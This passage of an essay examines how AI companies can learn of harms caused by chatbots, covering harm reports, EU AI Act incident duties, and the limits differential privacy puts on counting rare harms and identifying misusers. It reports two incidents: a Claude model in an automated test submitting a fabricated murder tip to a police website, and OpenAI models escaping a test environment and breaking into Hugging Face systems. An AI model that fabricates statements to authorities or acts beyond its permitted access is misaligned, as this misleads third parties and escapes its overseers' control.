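A company that keeps central logs could let users report an image more safely. The user would give the time of the conversation without attaching anything, and authorised staff would find the image in the company's records. Without logs, the only copy might be on the user's device, and the user might be afraid to keep it.

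### People who never report

Longpre and colleagues conclude that flaw reporting for AI "is not working at present", partly because people do not file reports. Their paper gives no estimate of how many harmed users do not report the harm, and without that number a company cannot tell from the reports it receives how much harm its model is causing.

The number of reports a company receives depends on how easy it is to complain, as well as on how many people are harmed. Suppose 1,000 people fall ill after following a chatbot's advice. Of these, 400 suspect the chatbot, 100 look for a way to complain and 40 complete the form, so the company receives one report for every 25 people harmed. If it then makes the feedback button easier to find, so that 200 people look for a way to complain and 80 complete the form, the number of reports doubles although the model is no more dangerous. The company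 could also reduce the number of reports by hiding the button, which would make its figures look better without making the model safer.

The people who report may also differ from those who don't. A user who spots an obvious error can report it immediately, while someone who falls ill a week later may never connect the illness with the chatbot. The reports would then contain too many obvious errors and too few of the subtle, harmful ones. A coin-flip survey of randomly chosen users would avoid some of this bias, because the company decides whom to ask. It would still miss people who hadn't made the connection.

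People who misuse AI also won't report themselves, and many of their victims don't file harm reports. A woman deceived by a fraudster's AI-written message can go to her bank or the police, but she may not know which AI company to complain to. The AI Incident Database accepts reports about any system, but it cannot search AI companies' records to trace the message.

### A false tip to the police

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes how Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, filled in a form on the Philadelphia police website PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com on 18 July 2026. The model falsely indicated that it might have information about an unsolved murder, and the police did not know they had received the statement.

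As part of an automated test, Anthropic had told the model to invent tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic's account of the test. The instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but they did not prohibit submitting forms. Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the street named on the page, but the page did not describe the killer.

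The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators. According to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), Anthropic discovered the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. On 7 October, the company told the police, who then found the tip in the website's records and called the delay "unacceptable".

The spam filter limited the damage, and nobody had set out to misuse the model. Even so, a harm-reporting system could not have uncovered the case. The police did not know the tip existed, and if they had read it, they would have had no reason to suspect Claude. Only Anthropic could connect the tip to the model, and it did so through its logs.

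Those logs recorded the company's own experiment, so keeping them did not expose any customer's private conversations. If a customer's AI agent had sent the same tip and the company had kept no logs, the police would have received a false statement that contained nothing to identify the model.

### What the EU AI Act requires

Some laws require the company itself to report harm. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems, or sell them under their own name, to report any serious incident to the national regulator (the market surveillance authority) in the country where it happened. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights.

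The full text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* tells the provider to report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The latest permitted date depends on the incident:

- The normal limit is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident.
- If someone has died, the limit is 10 days.
- For a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, it is two days.

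A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. It must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause.

These limits start when the provider, or in some cases the organisation using the system, becomes aware of the incident, so they leave out the time before discovery. Article 73 did not govern Anthropic's test in Philadelphia, but the case shows how long that time can be. The company told the police nine days after it found the tip, which is within a 15-day limit, but the 72 days before it found the tip would not have counted. A provider that keeps no logs and receives no harm reports might never become aware of an incident.

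The article also covers only high-risk systems. Examples in the European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan, and AI components in robot-assisted surgery. A general chatbot that answers a question about medicines does not clearly belong on that list, so the man's stay in hospital might not trigger the duty.

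Article 73 formally took effect on 2 August 2026, but it has almost no practical force yet. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules that define high-risk systems and set out their providers' main duties. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, Article 73 has no high-risk systems to apply to. The law firm Pinsent Masons also counts incident reporting among the delayed duties. Most systems on sale before the new dates will stay outside the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly.

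Companies are also waiting for final guidance on how to comply with Article 73. The law required the European Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft that September, but had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, described the revised dates in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models, those the Act classifies as posing systemic risk, already have a separate duty to report serious incidents under Article 55. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the Commission issued a form for this in November 2025. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, discusses a July 2026 case in which OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal test and broke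 into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI informed the EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Herbosch considers the incident reportable but warns that future ones may not be.

The AI Omnibus also gave some harm reports new legal weight from 2 December 2026. It bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems designed for this purpose, and it covers systems that can foreseeably be made to do it unless the provider has reasonable safeguards to prevent such images and to "correct observed or reported misuse". A woman who finds that someone has used an image generator to undress her in a photograph may never have had an account with the provider, but she may still be able to identify the generator and report it. A provider that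 ignores such reports may find it harder to show that its safeguards are adequate.

### Fingerprinting scripts and harm reports compared

FP-Fed's simulated browsers all used the same format to describe scripts and the same rule to label them, but harm reports have no common format or rule. Two people may describe the same bad answer differently. A reviewer who repeats the question may get a different reply, because chatbots often vary their wording and companies keep replacing their models.

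A company that wanted to train a detector on harm reports would first have to turn them into consistent examples with reliable labels.

| | Fingerprinting script | Harm report |
|---|---|---|
| Who labels it? | The browser, using a fixed rule | The person reporting, and then a reviewer who may disagree |
| Can someone reproduce it? | Usually, by loading the page again, although some sites send crawlers different scripts | Sometimes, if the reviewer has the full conversation and the same version of the model |
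| Are its features fixed? | Yes: FP-Fed's full version uses the same 1,514 numbers for every script | No: forms have between 7 and 53 fields and classify harms differently |
| Must a person act? | No, the browser records and labels scripts automatically | Yes, someone must notice the harm, connect it with an AI system and report it |

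## Does the privacy-utility trade-off hold when harms are rare?

FP-Fed is weak evidence that private training can handle harms few people encounter, because most people encounter fingerprinting. Only 0.41% of the scripts in its data did fingerprinting, but popular scripts run on many sites, and popular sites have many visitors. The 30 volunteers in the second study encountered fingerprinting on 471 of 3,000 sites, an average of about 16 of the 100 sites each person visited. A model trained on one simulated participant's scripts scored 0.78. Without privacy noise, Annamalai and colleagues needed only 100 participants to match a model trained on all the data.

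Serious harm from a chatbot probably affects a much smaller share of users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and in one week it tells 100 of them that a dangerous combination of two medicines is safe. That is one user in 100,000, so only about one in 1,000 random groups of 100 phones would include an affected one. The company wants to learn about the problem while giving each user a differential privacy guarantee of ε = 1 for the week.

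DP noise has to be large enough to hide any one person's contribution. A pattern shared by a million people is still easily detectable through that noise. Whether a pattern shared by 100 people is detectable depends on whether the company is counting a known harm, looking for a new one or training a model to recognise one.

### Counting 100 people among ten million

The easiest task is counting how many people received a particular piece of harmful advice. We assume for now that the company knows exactly which advice to look for, and that every phone can detect without error whether its owner received it. Each phone reports one "yes" or "no" for the week.

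With central DP, the server can draw its noise from the Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and longer tails than a bell curve. One user can change the count by at most 1, so noise with a standard deviation of √2/ε is enough. At ε = 1, that is about 1.4, and if the true count were 100, the published count would fall between 97 and 103 about 95% of the time.

With local DP, by contrast, the company could not tell this week from one in which nobody received the advice. In the most accurate version of the coin-flip survey, each phone sends the true answer with probability e^ε/(1 + e^ε), which is 73% at ε = 1, and otherwise sends the opposite answer. About 2.69 million unaffected users then send a false "yes". The 100 affected users raise the expected number of "yes" answers by only 46, while the standard deviation of that number is about 1,400. Correcting for the false answers multiplies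 both figures by about 2.2, so the company's estimate would average 100 with a standard deviation of about 3,000.

For N users, the standard deviation of the local estimate is √(N·e^ε)/(e^ε − 1). In the table, N is 10 million, and a harm counts as visible if its estimated count is at least three standard deviations above zero. Noise alone would produce a count that high about once in 700 weeks.

| ε | Central noise | Local noise | Fewest affected users a local count can show |
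|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14 | 31,600 | 95,000 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 3,030 | 9,100 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 260 | 780 |
| 9 | 0.2 | 35 | 105 |

A local count therefore needs an ε of just over 9 to show 100 affected users. At that setting, a phone gives a false answer about one time in 9,000. Anyone who thought a user had an even chance of being affected would be almost certain of it after seeing a "yes" from that user's phone.

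Detection would improve with more users, but far too slowly. If one user in 100,000 is affected and ε stays at 1, the chatbot would need about 83 billion users before the harm became visible in a local count.

Google ran into the limits of local DP with Gboard, its Android keyboard, which has to learn new words without collecting what people type. According to InfoQ (2025), an earlier method based on local DP needed weeks to process updates, particularly in languages with fewer users. Its replacement, which uses TEEs, processed 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025) describes local DP as "currently not practical" for training models across phones when it has to protect everything a user contributes.

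A compromise is to add a little noise on each phone and remove the senders' identities before the messages reach the server. *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) reports that with anonymous aggregation, the final list of US English words would meet a central differential privacy guarantee of ε = 0.315. Much of that protection comes from the anonymity, so users have to trust whoever removes their identities.

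### When false flags outnumber the harms

In practice, a classifier running on each phone will make some errors in identifying dangerous chatbot advice. Suppose it catches all 100 affected users but also flags 0.1% of the roughly 10 million others during the week. That produces about 10,000 false flags, so only about 1% of the flagged users received dangerous advice. Even this error rate is hard to achieve, because if a typical user has 20 conversations a week, the classifier must wrongly flag no more than about one in 20,000 harmless conversations.

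If the company knew the error rate exactly, it could subtract the expected 10,000 false flags. But the actual number would still vary by about 100 from week to week, which is as large as the harm the company wants to measure. Privacy noise of 1.4 raises the total error only from 100 to 100.01, so removing it would barely reduce the error. The company could instead strengthen the privacy guarantee to ε = 0.1, which would raise the total error to only about 101.

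The usual trade-off has almost disappeared here, because the classifier's mistakes have already ruined the count. Relaxing the privacy guarantee cannot repair them.

In practice, the company would not know the error rate that precisely. If a news story about one of the medicines prompted more people to ask about it, the error rate might rise from 0.100% to 0.101%. That would add 100 false flags and look exactly like a doubling of the harm. For even half of its flags to be correct, the classifier would have to flag no more than one unaffected user in 100,000.

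### Harms that nobody listed in advance

A company can count only the harms it has thought of. To find new ones, software on the phone or in a TEE could label each harm report with a short description, such as "said these two medicines are safe together". The company could then publish how many people's reports match each description.

Even with noise added to the counts, publishing a description that appears in only one person's report reveals that the report was in the data. Computer scientists call this problem partition selection. The usual solution, which *Lowering the cost of anonymization* explains, is to count the distinct users in each category, add Laplace noise and publish only the categories whose noisy counts exceed a fixed threshold. Harrison and Manurangsi (2026), in *Optimal partition selection with Rényi differential privacy*, trace this approach to a 2009 method for publishing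 search queries.

The threshold follows from the definition of DP. Assume each user contributes to at most one category. Without its only reporter, a category would not exist and the system could not publish it. With that reporter, the definition allows a probability of publication of at most δ. The threshold T must therefore satisfy

Pr[1 + noise > T] = ½·e^(−ε(T − 1)) = δ,

which gives

T = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε.

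With 10 million users, δ should be well below one in ten million, so this example uses δ = 10⁻⁸. At ε = 1, the threshold is 18.7. A category with 19 reporters has a 62% chance of publication, and one with 21 has about a 95% chance.

If all 100 affected users reported the advice, the company would certainly see it. If only 5% did, the category would have five reporters and a less than one-in-a-million chance of being published. Even 50 reports would almost certainly stay hidden if the software sorted them under five different descriptions with ten reports each.

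A better algorithm can do little to help publish categories with few reporters. *Differentially private partition selection* (Desfontaines, Voss and colleagues, 2022) gives the best possible rule when each user contributes to one category, and Harrison and Manurangsi extended it to a broader form of DP. Under the standard definition, a category with one reporter has at most a δ probability of being published. Each further reporter can multiply that probability by at most e^ε and add at most another δ. If δ is 10⁻⁸ and e^ε is about 2.7, it takes 19 reporters for the probability to pass 50%. The best rule raises the probability for 19 reporters from 62% to 77%, but for five reporters it is still below one in a million.

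Harrison and Manurangsi found that methods which add noise to the count, and can therefore publish it along with the category, perform slightly worse than the best method for publishing the category alone. They also proved that, for some privacy settings, no single method is best on every dataset when users can contribute to several categories.

A company could lower the threshold by weakening the privacy guarantee. At ε = 5, the threshold falls to about 4.5, and five reporters would have a 95% chance of making the category public. But one person's report could then change the probability of a result by a factor of up to 148, compared with 2.7 at ε = 1.

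Experiments with real text have produced similar cut-offs. *Differentially Private Set Union* (2020) tested ways to publish the words that appear in users' text. Its new algorithms released two to four times as many words as older algorithms did. One released a set about 95% as large as the set of words that at least 20 users used.

According to Google Research's *Securing private data at scale with differentially private partition selection*, items that belong to many users often survive the selection process, while an item that belongs to one user does not. This works well for a keyboard, because a new word is worth adding to the dictionary only if many people type it. Dangerous medical advice is worth knowing about even when only five people report it, but the same process could discard those reports.

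### Why 100 examples disappear in training

A company might want to train a model that recognises dangerous advice in any wording, as FP-Fed learns to recognise fingerprinting. We can use the noise in DP-FedAvg, FP-Fed's training algorithm, to estimate how many affected users this would require.

Let k be the number of participants whose data contains the harm. The server picks each participant with probability q, so an average round includes kq of them. In the best case, each of them sends an update of the maximum length S, and all of these updates push the model in the same direction. After the server divides by qW, the expected number of participants, they move the model by kqS/(qW). The noise in that direction has standard deviation zS/(qW). Dividing the first quantity by the second gives

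signal-to-noise ratio = kq/z.

The clipping limit and the total number of participants cancel out, leaving the expected number of affected people in a round divided by the noise setting.

Suppose q is 0.0001, so about 1,000 of the 10 million users take part in each round, and z is 1. If a fingerprinting script has reached one million users, the ratio is 100 and the model can learn the pattern almost immediately. If only 100 users have received the dangerous advice, the ratio is 0.01. Only about one round in 100 then includes an affected phone, and even in that round the phone's update is no larger than the noise.

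Training over many rounds helps because the signal grows in proportion to the number of rounds, R, while the noise partly cancels out and grows only with √R. The signal-to-noise ratio after 1,000 rounds is therefore about 0.3. Reaching 3 would take 90,000 rounds, and every extra round uses more of the privacy budget or requires a larger z.

The best case is also optimistic, because an affected user may have had 20 conversations that week, only one of them about the medicines. Most of the update from that phone would then concern other things, and clipping shrinks the whole update, including the useful part. *FedRAW* (2026) describes another difficulty when the server accepts updates as they arrive instead of waiting for a full round. Phones that hold rare labels may send updates less often, and those updates may have too little influence.

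### What experiments with rare classes have found

Nobody appears to have published an experiment with a harm as rare as one user in 100,000, but *Differential Privacy Under Class Imbalance* (Rosenblatt, Lut and colleagues, 2024) tested DP on eight small datasets with 8.6 to 130 common examples for every rare one. The paper also showed, in a simple mathematical example, that the error from privacy noise grows in proportion to this ratio. The ratio is about 240 in FP-Fed's data and 100,000 in the medicine example.

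A common remedy for imbalance is to copy the rare examples until the two classes are the same size. Under DP this severely weakens privacy, because every copy adds to one person's influence on the model. Rosenblatt and colleagues proved that if the training data holds each rare example m times, the guarantee goes from ε to mε. Balancing the medicine data would take about 100,000 copies of each affected user's data, which would turn ε = 1 into ε = 100,000.

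Giving rare examples more weight during training avoids this problem because clipping still limits each example's influence, but clipping also limits how much the extra weight can help. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that weighting improved a private logistic regression on most of the measures that suit rare classes. A private neural network did poorly even with weights. In a small demonstration with 1,000 points, about 100 of them rare, both classes were easy to separate without privacy. With privacy, the network labelled every point as common at ε = 1, and an unweighted logistic regression put its dividing line the wrong way round.

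The best results on the eight datasets came from generating artificial data with DP and training an ordinary model on a balanced sample of it. This method was most reliable on the datasets with the largest number of rare examples, a few hundred each. It works only when the data has few features. The eight datasets had between 6 and 32, compared with FP-Fed's 1,514, and a conversation is much more complicated than the data in either case.

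Overall accuracy can hide a large loss of accuracy on a rare group. *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs* (2026) compared ordinary and private versions of the same classifiers on several datasets. In one, covering about 30,000 bank customers, the private model's accuracy on customers with the favourable outcome fell by 55 percentage points for the younger group and 43 for the older group, to below 5% in both. Its accuracy on the remaining customers rose. This is what one would expect if the private model gave nearly everyone the same answer, as a harm detector would if it never flagged anything.

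The paper's explanation resembles the kq/z calculation. A group's signal grows roughly with the square root of the group's size, while the noise stays the same. In the experiments without DP, an attacker could also more easily work out whether someone was in the training data if they belonged to a small group. DP is therefore often most likely to erase the patterns of the people who most need its protection.

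DP can reduce accuracy on unusual examples even when their class is common. *Understanding the Impact of Differentially Private Training on Memorization of Long-Tailed Data* (2026) trained models on handwritten digits and small photographs, then compared their accuracy on typical and atypical images. Without DP, the models were about equally accurate on both. With DP at ε = 8, they were much less accurate on the atypical images. A model often classifies unusual examples correctly by memorising details of similar ones, and DP is designed to prevent a model from memorising any individual example.

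Clipping also causes some of the damage. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) found that clipping hurts classes with larger updates more, on top of the damage from having few examples. *Mitigating Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Learning through Bounded Adaptive Clipping* (2025) gives a simple example in which a private estimate of the average of two clusters of data settles on the larger cluster and ignores the smaller one.

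Some of the losses reported under DP may come from poor settings. *Private and Fair Machine Learning* (2025) reviews several studies that found uneven losses, but also cites a 2023 study which concluded that developers can avoid them by tuning training specifically for DP. Tuning may help with classes that have thousands of examples, but it is less likely to help a model learn a pattern that only 100 people in ten million have encountered.

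Federated learning makes the usual fixes harder to apply. Many methods for learning rare classes send the server extra information, such as a summary of each class, which creates new ways for private data to leak. *FedLTLib* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, lists rigorously combining DP with rare-class training as an open challenge.

### Larger groups and longer waits

At ε = 1, FP-Fed's score rose from 0.61 to 0.86 when the pool of participants grew from 10,000 to a million, although only about 100 people took part in each round. This worked because any 100 browsers would have encountered plenty of fingerprinting scripts. But if a harm affects one user in 100,000, only about one in 1,000 rounds of 100 phones will include an affected user, however large the pool is.

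Larger rounds are more promising. If 100,000 of the 10 million users took part in each round, q would be 0.01 and a round would include one affected user on average. Each person would also take part more often, so z would have to rise to roughly 2 to keep ε near 1 over 1,000 rounds. The ratio would then be 0.5 per round and about 16 over all of training, up from 0.3. In principle, a model could learn from 100 people this way. But if the dangerous conversation accounts for only a twentieth of each affected phone's update, the ratio over all of training falls to 0.8 and the noise again hides the pattern.

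Phones are often offline or busy, which makes such large rounds hard to organise. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (2026) describes a Google system in which phones upload encrypted data for later processing inside TEEs. The server can then schedule training to get the most accuracy from a given ε, without waiting for particular phones to be available. Google already uses the system for Gboard, where models train faster and are more accurate with smaller privacy budgets than before. The published results are for typing, where nearly every user has relevant data.

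Waiting longer also increases the number of people affected. If five new people report the medicine advice each week, the category will have 20 reporters after four weeks and an 86% chance of being published. The company must publish only once, at the end of the four weeks, because additional weekly releases would use more of the privacy budget. By then, the chatbot would have given the dangerous advice to 400 people.

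A longer period helps a company detect harm with a faulty classifier only if it knows the classifier's error rate. After nine weeks there would be 900 affected users, and the number of false flags would have a standard deviation of about 300, so the harm would just reach three standard deviations. But if the error rate is uncertain by even 1%, the resulting uncertainty in the number of false flags grows as fast as the harm does, so a longer period doesn't help.

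### Starting with public examples

A model can learn most of what it needs from public data before training on private data. Tobaben, Shysheya and colleagues (2023), in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, measured how much this reduces the need for private examples. They took image models pretrained on millions of public pictures and fine-tuned them with DP on a few examples of each class.

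Private training needed about 4 to 8 times as many examples per class at ε = 8, and 20 to 35 times as many at ε = 1, to match the accuracy of non-private training on five or ten. With ten or fewer examples per class, the private models did poorly. With 100 per class, the result depended on how closely the new task resembled the public pictures. The models exceeded 90% accuracy on ten kinds of everyday object at ε = 1, but reached just over 20% on photographs of house numbers at ε = 2.

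A hundred examples can therefore be enough when the task is familiar. However, each class in these tests had the same number of examples, so there were only 900 other images for each class's 100, whereas there are almost 10 million other users for the 100 affected chatbot users.

Tobaben and colleagues also ran a federated test closer to this situation, using about 400,000 photographs from some 50,000 people. A few labels were very common and many were rare. They scored the models by averaging precision over all the labels, so rare labels counted as much as common ones. Their best model scored 74.7% without DP and 59% at ε = 2, a substantial loss, though the model remained useful.

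For chatbot harms, a company could pre-train a classifier on published medical guidance and invented conversations. This would probably help most with dangers that doctors already know about, and less with new kinds of harm, which are missing from the public data because nobody has identified them yet. By contrast, in the fingerprinting study with real users, Annamalai and colleagues had a public crawl that already contained most of what the detector needed.

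### Counting a known pattern

The most practical option may be to find the harm by reading user reports and use DP only to measure it. The threshold of 19 reporters applies when the company wants to learn about a category without seeing individual reports. A person who presses a feedback button has usually agreed to let the company read the conversation. If five of the 100 affected users do this, staff can read all five reports, and even one might be enough to identify the problem.

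Staff could then write a narrow pattern, such as a conversation that names both medicines and includes an answer calling the combination safe. Each phone would check its own conversations for the pattern and contribute to a central DP count. If the pattern wrongly matched only one user in ten million, the total would be about 101, with noise of 1.4. The company would learn that the five reports represented about 100 people, without reading the other 95 conversations.

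The company can also publish counts for a fixed list of patterns without applying a threshold, because the list comes from staff and reveals nothing about users. Five matches would then be 3.5 standard deviations above zero at ε = 1. But noise causes false alarms on a long list. With 1,000 patterns and at most one match per user, about three patterns with no matches would show a count of five or more. If a single user could match as many as 20 patterns, the standard deviation of the noise on each count would have to rise to about 28. That would hide a harm that affected five people, though one that affected 100 would still be visible.

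A narrow pattern also misses the same mistake about a different pair of medicines, which a trained model might have caught. The pattern counts everyone who received the advice, including those who ignored it. The phones have no record of who took the medicines or became ill.

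## Can a differentially private system identify a single misuser?

To measure the dangerous medicine advice, the company only had to learn how many people received it. But to close the account of the fraudster who has a chatbot write messages from a fake bank, the company has to know which account is his. Statistics that protect each participant with a small ε can't identify it, and a better algorithm wouldn't help, because the limit follows from the definition of DP.

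### How often an accusation can be right

Suppose the company publishes statistics about all its users under DP, then applies a rule to the results to decide whether to accuse a particular user. Let S be the set of results that lead to an accusation. Let x be the dataset in which this user's conversations are fraudulent, and y the same dataset with harmless conversations in their place.

The rule's detection rate, D, is Pr[M(x) ∈ S], the chance of accusing him if he is guilty. Its false-alarm rate, F, is Pr[M(y) ∈ S], the chance of accusing him if he is innocent. Since x and y differ in one person's data, the definition of DP immediately gives

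D ≤ e^ε · F + δ.

At ε = 1 and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000, the detection rate is at most about 2.7 in 10,000, plus a negligible δ. If 100 of the chatbot's 10 million users are fraudsters, this would mean about 1,000 innocent people accused and, on average, at most about 0.027 fraudsters caught, or at least about 37,000 false accusations for every correct one.

A second limit comes from applying the definition to the results that do not lead to an accusation, with x and y swapped. This gives 1 − F ≤ e^ε · (1 − D) + δ, or

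D ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) · (1 − F − δ).

Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath proved in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) that a system is differentially private if and only if limits of this kind hold for every rule and every pair of datasets that differ in one person's data. A system that exceeded these limits would therefore not be differentially private at that ε and δ. The table uses whichever limit is lower, ignoring δ.

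| ε | Highest possible detection rate with 1 false alarm in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.011% |
| 1 | 0.027% |
| 5 | 1.5% |
| 8 | 30% |
| 10 | 99.995% |

Tolerating more false alarms doesn't solve the problem. Some yes-or-no questions depend on a single record, such as whether that record is anomalous. Asif, Papakonstantinou and Vaidya (2019) showed in *How to Accurately and Privately Identify Anomalies* that a private system must answer such questions wrongly with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), either when the record is present or when it is absent. At ε = 1, that is about 27%. A rule that made both kinds of mistake equally often would accuse about 2.7 million out of 10 million innocent users.

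### What ε = 10 allows

At ε = 10, e^ε is about 22,000. The first limit on the detection rate is then 220%, which rules out nothing, and the second is 99.995%.

A user who knows only that ε is 10 can't rule out that the published results expose him almost completely. But a high ε doesn't make a system good at detecting misusers, because ε is only an upper limit on how much the results can reveal about any one person. A system that published pure noise would also satisfy ε = 10 without catching anyone.

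How much an observer can learn depends on the kind of noise. In a coin-flip survey at ε = 10, a "yes" almost proves that the phone's owner is affected. Gaussian noise can be far more protective at the same ε. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) report in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* that a Gaussian system with ε = 10 and δ = 10⁻⁵ limits detection to about 4.3% at a false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000. They recommend that developers publish a different number, μ, which for Gaussian noise describes the limit at every false-alarm rate.

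A single ε can be misleading, as the 2020 US census shows. The Census Bureau reported ε = 19.61 for the population counts used to draw electoral districts, and that figure alone would permit almost perfect detection. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) examines the guarantee from which the Bureau calculated that figure and finds that, at a false-alarm rate of 1%, it is as strong as ε = 4.25. This limits detection to about 70%, which still allows a fairly successful attack.

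Raising ε to catch misusers would weaken privacy for every user, because the company has to choose the noise before it knows who the misusers are. Someone asking about HIV treatment would lose the same protection as a fraudster. Repeated releases also weaken privacy, because their ε values add up. After ten weekly releases at ε = 1 about the same users, the total is 10, and the company can no longer promise on the basis of ε alone that nobody is identifiable.

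### Learning a pattern and finding an instance

The limit applies to what the published results reveal about the people whose data went into them, so a company can still learn what fraud looks like. If thousands of users' conversations contain fake bank messages, a model can learn the messages' common features while revealing little about any one user, much as FP-Fed learned to recognise fingerprinting scripts.

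The company can then send the trained model to every phone. Any calculation on a differentially private result keeps the same guarantee, as long as it doesn't use the original data again. This property is called post-processing, and *Privacy for the Protected (Only)* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2015) states it as a lemma. A phone can therefore run the model any number of times without weakening the protection of the people whose data trained it.

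When the model runs on the fraudster's phone, it examines his conversations without added noise. If it catches 80% of fraudsters and wrongly flags one innocent user in 10,000, it would flag about 80 of the 100 fraudsters, compared with 0.027 for the rule based on published statistics. A model trained with differential privacy can still detect him accurately because the flag on his phone is not a published aggregate. Who sees the flag determines whether it harms his privacy or helps stop the fraud.

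A flag that only the user sees works well for someone who is about to follow bad advice. For example, a man who has asked about two medicines can read the warning and call a pharmacist. But a fraudster already knows that he is writing fake bank messages, so he learns from the warning only that the detector flagged them.

If the provider sees a phone's flag, it can act against the account. But the flags would also cover about 1,000 innocent users, so only about 7% of the flagged accounts would belong to fraudsters. Using differential privacy in training would not protect those 1,000 people, because it limits what the model reveals about its training data, not what the model's output reveals about someone it is later used to check. Adding noise to the flags would not solve this either, because at ε = 1, 27% of phones would have to send the wrong answer.

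The third possibility is that nobody sees the flag. The app could refuse to display the fake bank message and keep no record of the refusal. This would prevent some harm without exposing anyone, but the fraudster could keep his account and try again with different wording.

Browser fingerprinting avoids most of this conflict, because a flag there accuses another company's script and not the owner of the device.

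### Protecting everyone except the target

Another approach is to protect some people's privacy more than others'. *Private algorithms for the protected in social network search* (Kearns, Roth and colleagues, 2016) divides a population into a protected group and a targeted group, such as terrorists or people with a dangerous infection. An investigator has a record of who is in contact with whom but doesn't know who the targets are. The investigator can find out whether someone is a target by investigating them, for instance by reading their messages, but doesn't have the resources to investigate everybody.

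*Researchers Balance Privacy/Security in Network Analysis*, an article on the website of the Association of American Universities, explains how such a search can harm an innocent person. Betty has a rare disease, and her doctor, Alice, specialises in it. Betty is also related to Charlie, another doctor, whom the authorities are investigating for insurance fraud. They follow Charlie's contacts through Betty to Alice and find that her practice is committing the same fraud. If they arrest both doctors and Betty is the only link between them, people who know she is related to Charlie may work out that she is Alice's patient.

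Kearns and colleagues' definition, protected differential privacy, has the same formula as ordinary DP but compares fewer pairs of datasets. The probability of any result can change by at most a factor of e^ε when one protected person's contacts change. The definition promises nothing about the contacts that targets have with each other, or about who is a target. Their search works as follows:

1. Starting from a known target, the investigator checks all of that person's contacts, then all the contacts of each new target he finds, until there is nobody left to check in that group.
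2. He gives everyone he has not yet checked a score for closeness to the known targets, such as the number of contacts they share, and adds random noise to each score.
3. He checks people in order of their noisy scores until he finds another target, then returns to the first step.

The output is a list of confirmed targets. The first step needs no noise because the targets it finds depend only on links between targets. The noise in the second step protects people like Betty, who connect one group to another. The total privacy loss from finding k separate groups is (k − 1)ε, however many people the investigator checks.

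Kearns and colleagues tested the search on a network of 235,710 film actors, linked if they had appeared together, and another of 956,043 scientists, linked if they had written a paper together. They used a simulated infection to choose the targets, and set ε to 0.05 for each new group. When most targets belonged to one large group, the private search found almost as many as a search without noise. The gap was larger when the targets formed several medium-sized groups, and both searches did badly when the targets were scattered.

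A lone fraudster is close to the worst case. If 100 fraudsters have no contact with one another, each counts as a separate group, and finding them all at the same setting would require a total ε of 4.95. One innocent person's contacts could then change the probability of a result by a factor of about 140. An AI company may also lack a useful network to search, since chatbot users mostly talk to the chatbot, not to each other.

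The method's assumptions cause more serious difficulties. The investigator must already hold everyone's contact records, so the proposal limits what search results reveal but does not reduce what the investigator collects. He must also be able to check people in secret and without error. If he had to interview a person's family, the interview could reveal that the person was close to a target.

The guarantee also doesn't limit how many innocent people the investigator checks. Kearns and colleagues point out in the 2015 version of their paper that an investigator who checked the entire population would satisfy the definition perfectly, with ε = 0, because he would never use the contact records. They call the checks "intrusion" and treat them as a separate loss of privacy, which the investigator can reduce by accepting less protection in the published results. For a chatbot company, checking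 a user would presumably mean reading his conversations, which many users want to prevent.

Somebody also has to decide who counts as a target. The AAU article acknowledges that the algorithms can't do this, and that agencies would have to adopt them voluntarily. A reader commenting under Schneier's *Research on Balancing Privacy with Surveillance* (2016) objected that the US Constitution requires probable cause against a specific person, and that searching for a "subpopulation" reverses the order. Lin (2016), in *A First Step in Facilitating Searches for Bad Guys*, was more favourable, accepting that innocent people would still lose some privacy but considering it an advance that officials could now state the trade-off explicitly. That is a fair argument for using the method when an agency already holds the data and will search it anyway, but a weak one for collecting the data.

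Kearns and colleagues treat being a target as a fixed fact, separate from the private data. They leave open the case where the private data determines who is a target. Chatbot misuse is such a case, because a fraudster's conversations are what make him a misuser. Asif and colleagues propose a privacy definition for the related problem of finding anomalous records, meaning records that few others resemble. Their "sensitive privacy" fully protects every record that is normal, or would become normal if a small number of other records changed. Records that would still be anomalous after such changes get less protection, so a system can identify them more accurately.

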